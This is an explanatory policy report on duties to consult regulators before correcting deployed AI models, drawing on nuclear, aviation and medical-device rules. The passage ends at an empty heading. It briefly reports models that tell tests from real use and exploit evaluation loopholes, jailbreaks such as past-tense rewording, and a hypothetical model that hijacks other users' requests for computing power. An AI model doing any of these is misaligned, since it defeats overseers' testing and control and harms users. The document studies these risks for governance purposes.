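# Duties to consult regulators before corrective action on deployed AI systems

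## What is corrective action on a deployed AI model, and what would a duty to consult add?

Corrective action on a deployed AI model is any step a company takes after release to reduce a danger the model poses. The step can be as small as closing one abusive account or as large as withdrawing the model from everyone. Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability, mostly decide on such steps alone. A duty to consult would require them to present a proposed step to a regulator and consider its comments before acting, but they would still make the decision. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine and banking all have broadly similar rules, some much stricter.

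### Why dangers surface after release

Developers test their models before release, but the tests miss some problems. Nobody can write a test for every use of a general-purpose system, and small changes in the wording of a request can change how a model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after the model is released.

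Safeguards that held up in testing can later fail to a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance.

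A model can also become more dangerous after passing its tests, which *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) treats as the other main source of trouble after release. Researchers find new ways to build on a model, such as connecting it to outside tools or wrapping it in software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. Developers also ship small updates that may never go through the original checks. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, because customers asked for it. Agent programs that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become usable, and an opposition group soon uses them to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. A test under the old limit would have revealed little about this risk, even though the model itself has not changed.

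### The available corrections

The same paper introduced the idea that developers should prepare for such moments with a worked-out set of corrections and a plan for using them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote it at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They took the procedure from cybersecurity and much of the list of corrections from Shevlane and colleagues' published work on safety controls. They had little else to draw on. In a companion report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) reviewed the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023 and found gaps that included monitoring and incident response after release.

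The paper sorts corrections into five kinds:

- Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or turns this round and cuts off everyone except a list of approved customers, such as emergency services.
- Limits on frequency. It caps the number of prompts, of calls the model makes to other software, of end users, or of applications that run on the model.
- Limits on capabilities. It filters outputs, shortens the text that the model can take into account at once, stops customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), or tries to train a dangerous skill out of it.
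- Limits on uses. It bans high-stakes applications, cuts the model off from the web and other tools, or offers a narrower version.
- Shutdown. This runs from taking the model off the market, through cutting power to the servers, to destroying it.

Developers can combine these, for instance by disabling one feature for everyone except outside auditors, who keep full access. Later lists are similar, though *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds rolling a model back to a saved version known to be safe. Documented procedures are less complete than these lists. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for procedures to slow, suspend, retire or terminate a hosted service and found four vendors that offered them, each only in part. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company promises removal from the market "as a last resort" but doesn't specify precisely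 what would trigger it.

O'Brien and colleagues give government a modest role. A company that confirms a serious incident should alert the relevant agencies immediately, and they may help to limit the spread and protect critical infrastructure, but the company does not need their agreement to act. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model has been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. At about five in the morning, with the chief executive asleep, the head of the security team decides to shut the model down, and the team alerts its contacts in government. The paper leaves for future research the question of who should share the authority to start a correction. A duty to consult would therefore extend the framework beyond what the paper proposes.

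The scheme also assumes a hosted model, which users reach through servers that the developer or its partners control. A change on those servers reaches every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces. Whoever holds a copy can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Download sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against anyone determined.

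Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if an open model turns out after release to carry unacceptable risk, the response has to shift to hosting platforms and the companies that build on the model. For open models, then, the main decision worth consulting anyone about is whether to release them. Open models also limit what correcting a hosted model can achieve, because a patient attacker who loses access to the hosted model may soon find an open substitute. In late 2025, open models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* update.

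### When a correction does harm

The main reason to consult anyone before correcting a deployed model is that the correction can harm people who depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, too soon for many businesses to have come to depend on either. Anthropic says its Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people by June 2026. Shutting down a model that runs inside other companies' products can break those products, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths. Smaller corrections can also break products. For example, if the developer shortens the text that a model accepts, every longer prompt that a customer's software sends will fail. The main remedy O'Brien and colleagues propose is to arrange in advance for safety-critical customers to fall back on an earlier model,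 ordinary software, or human staff.

A hasty correction can also destroy evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists preserving evidence among the tasks of incident response, whose scope must include prompts, outputs, data sources and tool permissions. If the company overwrites the faulty version, or deletes an account along with its logs, investigators may never learn whether the fault lay in the model, a filter or a connected tool. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks, and said that the policy had real drawbacks in its dealings with customers.

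A repair can also introduce new faults. An external filter leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can remove it. Changes inside the model's layers are harder to reverse. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), undoing them means restoring a complete saved copy. Tests may also miss the side effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The fine-tuning wasn't intended as a safety fix, but a safety fix that works by fine-tuning could go wrong in the same way.

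Finally, a correction can tip off an attacker, who learns from a new filter that the company has found the vulnerability. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes hold back an automatic response so that an intruder does not realise anyone is watching. They use the time to find out who the intruder is, what they want and how to keep them out.

Companies also have reasons to do too little about a dangerous model, including lost revenue, service contracts and competitors who keep selling. A regulator could in principle help them avoid doing either too much or too little. It may know which hospitals or utilities rely on the model, that another developer has reported the same flaw, or that the police are already following the attacker, and the developer will often know none of this. A duty to consult would add that information and a second opinion from someone whose income does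 not depend on the answer. But consulting would take time, and the duty assumes that the regulator has this knowledge.

### Notify, consult, consent, order

In a hypothetical case, an outside researcher shows a developer at seven on a Friday evening that a safeguard on its widely used hosted model fails for one class of request. The model normally refuses to help make toxic chemicals, but it answers if the question is inside an uploaded document. They don't know whether anyone else has noticed.

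The developer has three options. It can start filtering uploaded documents within an hour, but the filter will block some legitimate chemists and probably miss some rewordings. It can switch off document uploads, which will certainly close this route but also stop the work that law firms and clinics do with uploaded files. Or it can withdraw the model, which also deals with any related weaknesses the developer has not yet found but cuts off every user.

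What the regulator has to do with that choice depends on the rule in force.

| Rule | Who decides | When the company may act | On the Friday evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | The company | At once; it tells the regulator before or after, without waiting for a reply | The filter goes live at eight and a report follows |
| Duty to consult | The company, after considering the regulator's comments | Once the regulator has had its chance to comment | The company sends over its preferred option, reads the reply, then chooses |
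| Prior consent | The regulator, on the company's proposal | Only after the regulator agrees | Uploads stay open, unfiltered, until an official approves a fix |
| Power to order | The regulator | When the order says, whether or not the company wanted to act | The regulator can require withdrawal even if the company prefers a filter |

Reporting serious incidents under the EU AI Act's code of practice, which Tse and colleagues mention, is a duty to notify. The most conspicuous use so far of the power to order came in June 2026, when US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off all access to its two newest models, as *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported.

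In practice these rules overlap. A duty to consult that sets no deadline for the regulator's reply works much like a requirement for prior consent, because a company that has heard nothing cannot safely act. The regulator's comments carry more weight if it can also order the company to do what it declines to do voluntarily. An emergency exception lets a company act first and report afterwards, so during an emergency a duty to consult or obtain consent becomes a duty to notify.

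It also matters whether the rule applies to each corrective action or to a plan that the company writes beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues want some corrections to happen automatically, because a user would already have a dangerous output by the time a person reviewed it. A regulator could comment on the thresholds that trigger these corrections, but not on each correction individually. The paper cites a precedent from US chemical security, where rules required plants to submit site security plans that the government approved or rejected.

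### Restricting, modifying and returning to service

A rule need not treat every decision about a model the same way. In the invented case, the company restricts its model on Friday night. Over the following days or weeks, it may modify the model by training it to refuse the requests that got through. Later, it has to decide whether to restore what it took away.

Restriction is the urgent decision, so delay does the most harm here. A mistaken restriction does the least harm because it can usually be reversed, unless the model has been destroyed. Modification is slower. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to need considerable experiment and testing to make sure that the patch works and has not caused new problems, which leaves time for a regulator to read the results. Their five categories do not separate restriction from modification, so anyone drafting a duty to consult would have to redraw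 them. "Limits on capabilities", for example, covers both output filters, which restrict a model, and retraining, which modifies it. They concede in a footnote that retraining may only steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them.

The case for acting quickly is weaker when returning a model to service. Waiting prolongs the disruption for users, but haste can bring back the original danger. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that in far graver incidents, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control, relaxing containment before eliminating the threat puts everyone back where they started. Commercial pressure encourages haste, since service contracts may promise customers minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into those contracts. They also recommend a formal process for authorising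 any return, ideally with outside auditors and testers, and an "extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can cause catastrophe.

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to proposing prior consent in their shutdown options, which include a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves re-release. They point to the Covid-19 vaccine trials, in which a company could pause a trial on its own judgement but regulators reviewed the restart. AstraZeneca needed approval in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues call that process cumbersome, and add that pausing an AI model may in some cases cost far less than pausing a vaccine.

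## When must nuclear operators and aircraft makers get a regulator's agreement before acting?

Reactor crews rarely need a regulator's permission to shut down a reactor, and airlines rarely need it to ground their aircraft. Companies in both industries do need a regulator's agreement to change an approved design in a way that matters for safety, and often to restart after a serious fault. Nuclear and aviation rules differ on who decides which changes matter for safety, but both provide for cases where there is no time to ask.

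### How US reactor operators sort their own changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each American power reactor based on a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents its designers analysed and the methods they used. The NRC's regulation 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*) governs departures from that description. An operator may make a change without the NRC's prior consent only if the change leaves the technical specifications (the operating limits written into the licence) as they are and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise, the operator must first obtain a licence amendment.

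A nuclear operator needs a license amendment if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident in the plant's safety report. It also needs one if the change could cause a type of accident the report never considered, or make safety equipment fail with a different result from those in the report.

Suppose an operator wants to replace the separate analogue controllers on two cooling pumps with digital ones that run the same software. A single bug could then stop both pumps, but the safety report may cover only the loss of one pump at a time. If so, this would be a malfunction with a different result, and the operator would need an amendment even if the digital controllers failed less often.

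Another criterion requires an amendment if an operator switches to a different method of analysis, unless the NRC has already approved that method for the same use. The operator may still adjust its existing method if the results stay conservative or essentially the same. Without this criterion, an operator could make a risky change look safe by changing the calculations.

The operator itself decides whether a change needs a licence amendment. If it decides that none is needed, it must write down why. It must also keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the regulator may learn of a change up to two years after it was made. This system depends on operators applying the criteria honestly and consistently. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule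 from July 2026, the agency wrote the current criteria because operators had applied the earlier ones inconsistently.

Operators also have a strong reason to avoid changes that need a licence amendment. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that, under new hearing rules published in November 2026, contested amendments generally go into a track that usually follows a 12-month schedule.

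### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's rules lets a nuclear operator take reasonable action that departs from its licence when the public needs protection immediately and no action within the licence that would protect people equally well is "immediately apparent". The words "immediately apparent" mean that the crew does not have to prove that no alternative within the licence existed. The NRC proposed this exception in a 1982 announcement because operators had been reluctant to break the terms of their licences in an emergency. The same test appears in the eCFR's text of Part 53, a new set of reactor rules that the NRC finalised in March 2026.

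At minimum, a licensed senior operator must still approve the departure under 50.54(y), as the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explained. The NRC examines and licenses senior operators individually, and they work on shift at the plant, so approval doesn't have to wait for an executive.

The operator must then tell the NRC as soon as practical, and always within one hour, under eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. While the event continues, it must immediately report whether its protective measures are working and any plant behaviour it does not understand. If the NRC asks, it must also keep a line open continuously. NRC staff can use that line to question the crew and offer advice, which comes close to consultation, but the crew doesn't have to wait for them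 before acting.

Operators have a lighter duty when the technical specifications require a shutdown: they must notify the NRC within four hours of starting it. They need the regulator's agreement only if they want to avoid the shutdown. According to NRC guidance, the agency can decline to enforce a limit for a limited time when a temporary breach would otherwise force a power reduction or shutdown with no corresponding safety benefit. The agency calls this a notice of enforcement discretion. It exists because shutting down also puts some stress on a plant, and it lets the regulator prevent a corrective action from doing needless harm.

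### What the rewrite had changed by late 2026

These rules were still in force in late 2026, although the NRC was rewriting most of its regulations. President Trump ordered the rewrite in May 2025 and gave the agency 18 months to finish, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The NRC was going to miss that deadline for both 50.59 and 50.72. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, lists 26 February 2027 for the final rule amending 50.59 and 31 March 2027 for a separate rule on operational oversight. In October 2026 the NRC called a different rule, on reusing government test data, its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

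The proposal for 50.59 would let operators make more changes without the NRC's prior agreement. For the two criteria about how often accidents and malfunctions happen, an operator could use a computer model of the plant's risks that the NRC had accepted in an earlier application. The operator would have to show that the change barely affects the calculated frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactivity, and that the plant keeps its safety margins and its layers of backup. The remaining criteria would still apply.

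Operators could also adopt new methods of analysis without asking the NRC each time, provided it had approved their programme for checking such methods. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that this would allow "licensee-led evaluations". The NRC argues that the present rule discourages better tools, because even a more accurate calculation counts as a departure from the approved one.

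The emergency exception looks secure. In a 2023 review of 50.72, NRC staff concluded that the agency could drop six kinds of report on non-emergency events, but the NRC's slides recommended no change to the one-hour report on emergency departures. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the September 2026 proposal would update the reporting of non-emergency events and cut routine paperwork.

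### Consent, approval and direction in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) leaves more of the work of classifying modifications to each site. It attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. Condition 22, which covers modifications, has no equivalent of the eight American criteria. Each licensee writes its own arrangements for controlling modifications, which must classify them by their importance to safety and, where appropriate, divide them into stages. ONR can then choose any modification and require the licensee to get its consent before starting it or moving from one stage to the next.

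Three terms in the British conditions have precise meanings:

- **Consent** releases a particular activity. If ONR has specified that a step needs consent, the licensee waits for it.
- **Approval** freezes a document. Once ONR approves a licensee's arrangements, the licensee cannot alter them without further approval, though it can go on working under them.
- **Direction** is an order to do something, and corresponds to the power to order. ONR uses it rarely, for matters of major or immediate importance to safety.

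Under Condition 31, ONR can direct a licensee to shut down any plant, operation or process within a period ONR sets, and the licensee then cannot restart without ONR's consent. Under Condition 22, ONR can likewise direct a licensee to stop a modification already in progress, and the licensee needs ONR's consent to resume it.

Restarting can take a long time even when the company chose to shut down. In March 2018 EDF, the operator of the Hunterston B power station in Scotland, took one of its reactors offline to inspect the graphite core and found more cracks than it had expected. The reactor stayed shut while EDF built a new safety case. ONR allowed it to restart in August 2020, but only for about six months of operation. EDF spent most of the shutdown inspecting the core and making the engineering case for restart, and the reactor was safe in the meantime.

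### From a defect report to an airworthiness directive

In aviation, several companies share these decisions because the firm that designed an aircraft seldom operates it. In the United States, the process usually begins with the manufacturer, which must report a failure, malfunction or defect to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under 14 CFR 21.3 when it determines that the fault has caused, or could cause, any of several listed dangerous occurrences. These include engine failures, certain fires and flight control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The manufacturer must report within 24 hours of making that determination, but a report due on a weekend can wait until Monday. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that learned of a failed safeguard on a Friday evening could wait until Monday to report it.

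The manufacturer usually also sends airlines a service bulletin that recommends an inspection, repair or new procedure. Most airlines don't have to follow it unless the FAA makes it compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive under Part 39 of its regulations. The FAA does this after finding that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. A directive can require inspections, restrict how crews fly the aircraft, or set a deadline for repairs. It is illegal to fly an aircraft without complying. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, but when the danger is urgent it sends an emergency directive straight to owners and operators and takes comments later.

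If a fix changes the design, the manufacturer needs the FAA's approval. Part 21 treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as strength, reliability or airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting the data, but for a major change it must submit the data and obtain approval. If the FAA considers a redesign necessary to correct an unsafe condition, it can require the manufacturer to propose one.

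Aircraft return to service one at a time. A mechanic or repair station with the proper authority carries out the approved work, records it and signs off the aircraft. The FAA does not normally inspect each aircraft. An airline can ask the FAA to accept a different fix.

The process can move fast when the fix already has approval. On 28 November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Airbus had been investigating a JetBlue flight that suddenly lost altitude a month earlier. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring a correction before each aircraft's next flight with passengers. Most aircraft only needed to return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

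### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through the same process with much worse results. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. That sensor was faulty, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

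The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moves the tail surface. The directive did not name MCAS or require software changes. Boeing began work on a redesign while the aircraft stayed in service.

In an internal risk assessment completed on 3 December, five weeks after the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA assumed that only about one crew in a hundred would fail to cope with the fault. Officials let the aircraft keep flying because they expected the new instructions to limit the risk until Boeing finished the software. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year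 later.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. MCAS had again acted on a false sensor reading. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia followed within hours. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union acted on 12 March. That evening the FAA said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded the MAX on the morning of 13 March after studying satellite tracking data that suggested the two crashed flights had followed similar paths. The FAA grounded it that afternoon, citing the satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

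| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | 6 September 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The order reversed when the aircraft returned to service, with the FAA going first. This was partly because the FAA had certified the original design and other authorities waited for it to approve the repair. Canada and the EU went beyond the FAA's decision by adding a procedure for silencing a distracting false alarm in the cockpit.

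The American grounding lasted about 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compared two sensors, acted only once for each event, and could no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA published its draft directive for comment in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions. The final version also required airlines to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new simulator training.

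No MAX crashed during the three days the FAA took to act in March 2019. The harmful decision came the previous winter, when the agency relied on a change to the manual despite an alarming estimate of the risk. The FAA had made that estimate itself, so dependence on Boeing cannot be the whole explanation.

The FAA's dependence on Boeing shaped what it understood about the aircraft. The agency delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer because it lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing's early safety analysis described a weak version of MCAS. Boeing later let the system move the tail surface about four times as far at low speed but did not update the analysis. In an October 2019 review, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through separate groups. This made it hard for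 anyone there to see the system's full effect. In a settlement with US prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The reporting duty did not fill the gap, because it depends on the manufacturer's judgement. In 2017 Boeing engineers found that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing decided that this did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update. The FAA learned about the fault only after the Lion Air crash. A diligent regulator in that position can still be wrong, because it relies on an analysis that the company wrote before anyone knew about the problem.

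In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the employees who act on its behalf. The agency was firmer in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day, then refused to approve Boeing's inspection instructions until it had data from an initial 40 inspections. On 24 January it cleared each aircraft to return to service after passing inspection. Collecting its own evidence from the aircraft did not delay the FAA much, though a loose panel is much easier to inspect than flight control software.

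### What carries over to AI

The emergency exception would work for AI with few changes. A law could specify the most junior role that may approve the action and require a report within an hour. These rules would suit the security chief in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, who shuts down a model at five in the morning. AI has no equivalent of the NRC's licence for senior operators, so the law would have to rely on the company to appoint someone competent.

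Letting operators stop without permission but requiring consent to restart could also work for AI, though it would fit less well. Other power stations can usually replace the output of a closed reactor, and passengers can take another flight. But businesses that depend on a hosted model may have no substitute ready, so AI regulators might need something like the NRC's enforcement discretion.

The sorting test is harder to copy for AI. Section 50.59 works because each plant has a detailed description, a list of analysed accidents and, for many of them, a calculated frequency, so an operator can check whether a change makes a known accident more likely. AI developers publish test results and safety frameworks, but there is no agreed list of the accidents a general-purpose model can cause, or reliable figures for how often they would happen. A developer would therefore have no baseline for judging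 whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in their frequency.

A reactor or an aircraft keeps its approved design for decades, and engineers can list the changes made to it. Hosted models change far more often. If every significant change needed something like a licence amendment, the developer might replace the model before the regulator had ruled on it. The NRC's proposal for methods of analysis suggests a better fit, in which the regulator would approve a company's process for testing and releasing changes, then check that the company follows it. Some medical device rules already work in a similar way.

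Rollback is a partial exception. Airbus could correct thousands of aircraft in a weekend because the older software had already passed certification. An AI regulator could likewise agree in advance that a developer may always go back to a version the regulator has reviewed. The developer would have to keep that version ready to run, and the older model might be vulnerable to jailbreaks discovered since then.

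The MAX case suggests that having a regulator comment on a company's proposal may add little beyond a formal sign-off if the company also supplies all the evidence. To avoid this, an AI regulator would need direct access to the model and its logs, and staff able to test them. Even an established regulator can lose such staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior and experienced staff, FedScoop reported.

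Airworthiness directives also depend on two conditions that AI lacks. First, aviation authorities keep registers of aircraft, so a directive can reach and legally bind whoever is responsible for each one, but nobody keeps a register of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model. Second, the FAA can publish the details of a defect such as a cracked bracket because publicity does not make it worse. A public notice describing a jailbreak would teach more people to use it, so an AI regulator would have to send at least some of its directives in confidence.

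## How are safety fixes to medicines and medical devices cleared?

European Union rules for medical devices come closer to a duty to consult than anything in nuclear power or aviation. Unless the matter is urgent, device makers must tell a regulator about a safety fix before making it and let the regulator comment on the warning they send to users. American device makers usually act first and report within ten working days. For medicines, US law sorts changes by risk, so a company can strengthen a warning immediately but needs approval to weaken one.

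### The European duty to consult

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) covers medical devices from sticking plasters to pacemakers, including medical software. When a device already on the market could seriously harm someone, the manufacturer may need to recall it, update its software or change its instructions. Under Articles 87 to 89, the manufacturer must report such a step, called a field safety corrective action, to the national regulator before carrying it out.

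The manufacturer must also write a field safety notice, which tells users what is wrong, how dangerous it is and what they should do. The notice must not understate the risk. Before sending it, the manufacturer submits a draft to the regulator for comment.

The regulator comments on the notice, while the manufacturer only has to report the fix itself. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the notice lists everything users must do. For example, if a company plans to tell hospitals to keep using a faulty pump and check it daily, a regulator that thinks they should stop using it can object when it reads the draft notice. The regulator must also assess whether the planned fix is adequate and whether the device needs a different one.

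The manufacturer can go ahead without the regulator's agreement. But other articles let a regulator require corrective action if it finds an unacceptable risk, and restrict or recall the device if the company does too little. A company that ignores the regulator's comments may therefore soon receive an order.

The regulation sets no deadline for comments. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, sets one in guidance that isn't legally binding. The latest version gives the regulator two weekdays, according to QbD Group's *Second revision to MDCG 2023-3 Guidance document released*. MedNet EC-REP, a firm that represents foreign manufacturers in Europe, points out that the previous wording was "48 working hours". Someone could have read that as six eight-hour days. Under the new wording, a regulator that receives a draft on Friday evening could still keep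 it until Tuesday.

In urgent cases the manufacturer can act without reporting in advance or waiting for comments. Articles 87 to 89 do not define urgency, so the manufacturer has to decide whether a case is urgent and defend that decision later. In the invented Friday evening case, the developer could filter uploaded documents at once because anyone might exploit the flaw that night. If it decided a week later to retrain the model, its claim to urgency would be much weaker, and it would have to send its plan and draft notice first.

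If regulators in several member states doubt a proposed fix, the regulation also lets them appoint one regulator to coordinate the assessment, by default the one where the manufacturer has its registered office. Each national regulator can still make its own assessment and take its own measures, but the notice should normally be the same everywhere. An AI law would need something similar, since a change to a hosted model can reach every country at once and a developer could not follow 27 conflicting sets of comments.

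### Reporting incidents and preserving evidence

Often a manufacturer first learns that it needs a fix when something goes wrong. The regulation sets outer limits for reporting serious incidents:

- 2 days for a serious public health threat
- 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health
- 15 days for any other serious incident

The reporting deadlines are in calendar days, counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, according to MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023). Manufacturers must report public health threats immediately, and other serious incidents as soon as they see a reasonable possibility that the device was the cause. They can send an incomplete report and finish it later. If they are unsure whether an incident qualifies, they must still report it on time.

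Near misses count too. If a nurse notices that a pump is delivering the wrong dose and steps in before it hurts the patient, the manufacturer has to consider what would have happened if the nurse hadn't. Indirect harm also counts, such as a doctor's wrong diagnosis based on a faulty test result. MDCG lists a cyberattack on life-supporting devices as an example of a serious public health threat. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, follows the device rules closely.

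Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They have to decide beforehand how they will detect such a rise. Reporting such trends could suit AI well, because a single user who gets past a safeguard may cause no harm worth reporting, but a sudden increase in successful attempts would suggest that a new jailbreak is spreading.

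Article 89 also protects evidence. During an investigation, a manufacturer must inform the regulator before altering the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but it doesn't have to wait for permission. For example, taking apart the only pump that failed could destroy the proof of why it failed.

An AI developer is better placed to preserve evidence, since it can save an exact copy of the model and its filters before changing anything. A law could therefore let the developer repair a model immediately if it first saves that copy and the relevant logs. If the model was using a website or another company's software at the time of the incident, investigators would also need a record of what it received from them.

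The European Union is revising these rules but seems likely to keep the duty to consult. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days but leave the advance report and the draft notice unchanged. The proposal is meant to cut costs for manufacturers, so the Commission presumably did not consider these two duties a major burden. That is weak evidence, because the Commission also had much larger costs to address, such as certification.

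None of this was law by early December 2026. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament planned to vote later that month. In mid-2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, was still working towards its own position.

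### American device makers report afterwards

In the United States, a device maker can begin a recall or repair without first telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under 21 CFR 806, it must report the action within ten working days of starting if the purpose was to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a legal violation that might pose one. The FDA relaxed this requirement for some cybersecurity flaws in guidance issued in 2016. A company did not have to report if nobody had suffered serious harm and the company warned customers within 30 days, fixed the flaw within 60, and belonged to a group that shares information about such flaws.

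The FDA then sorts recalls into three classes. A class I recall involves a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, as with heart pump catheters that were piercing the wall of patients' hearts. In class II, the harm is likely to be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote. In class III, the device is unlikely to hurt anyone, as when a manufacturer printed the wrong expiry date on a package. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 3,934 recalls in the five fiscal years to September 2024. About 9 percent were class I and 88 percent class II.

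The FDA classifies recalls by severity, but too late for the class to guide the company's first steps. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 business days from the start of a class I recall to classify it, down from 45 in 2020. By then the company has already decided whether to withdraw the device or only warn people about it. The class mainly helps the FDA decide which recalls to watch most closely. An AI law that tied particular steps to levels of severity would need the developer to assign a provisional level on the first day, which the regulator could then change.

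A company recalling a product writes a strategy covering whom it will contact and how, and the FDA can recommend changes. FDA officials told the GAO that they have no legal power to make the company adopt those changes. Hospitals and patients may then receive different advice from the company and the regulator, which some of the groups the GAO interviewed found confusing. The GAO recommended that the health department consider whether the FDA needs more authority over recall strategies, and the department said it was considering this. In Europe, the regulator reads the notice before it goes out, which avoids some of this confusion.

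A regulator with the right to comment also needs enough staff to review what companies submit. FDA officials said they often skip company progress reports and in-person checks so that staff can concentrate on class I recalls and the early stages of other recalls. The agency receives between two and four million reports of harm or malfunction a year. Its recall office had planned to hire three more staff and a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 prevented this.

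The shortage is most visible at the end of a recall, when the FDA has to confirm that the company has done everything it reasonably could. The FDA aims to do this within three months of the company finishing, but it missed that target for 74 percent of the recalls it closed, and it took an average of 263 business days for class I recalls. Industry groups told the GAO that patients may avoid a device that the manufacturer has already repaired because the recall is still officially open. An AI regulator that had to approve every return to service could cause the same problem.

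### Ordering a recall

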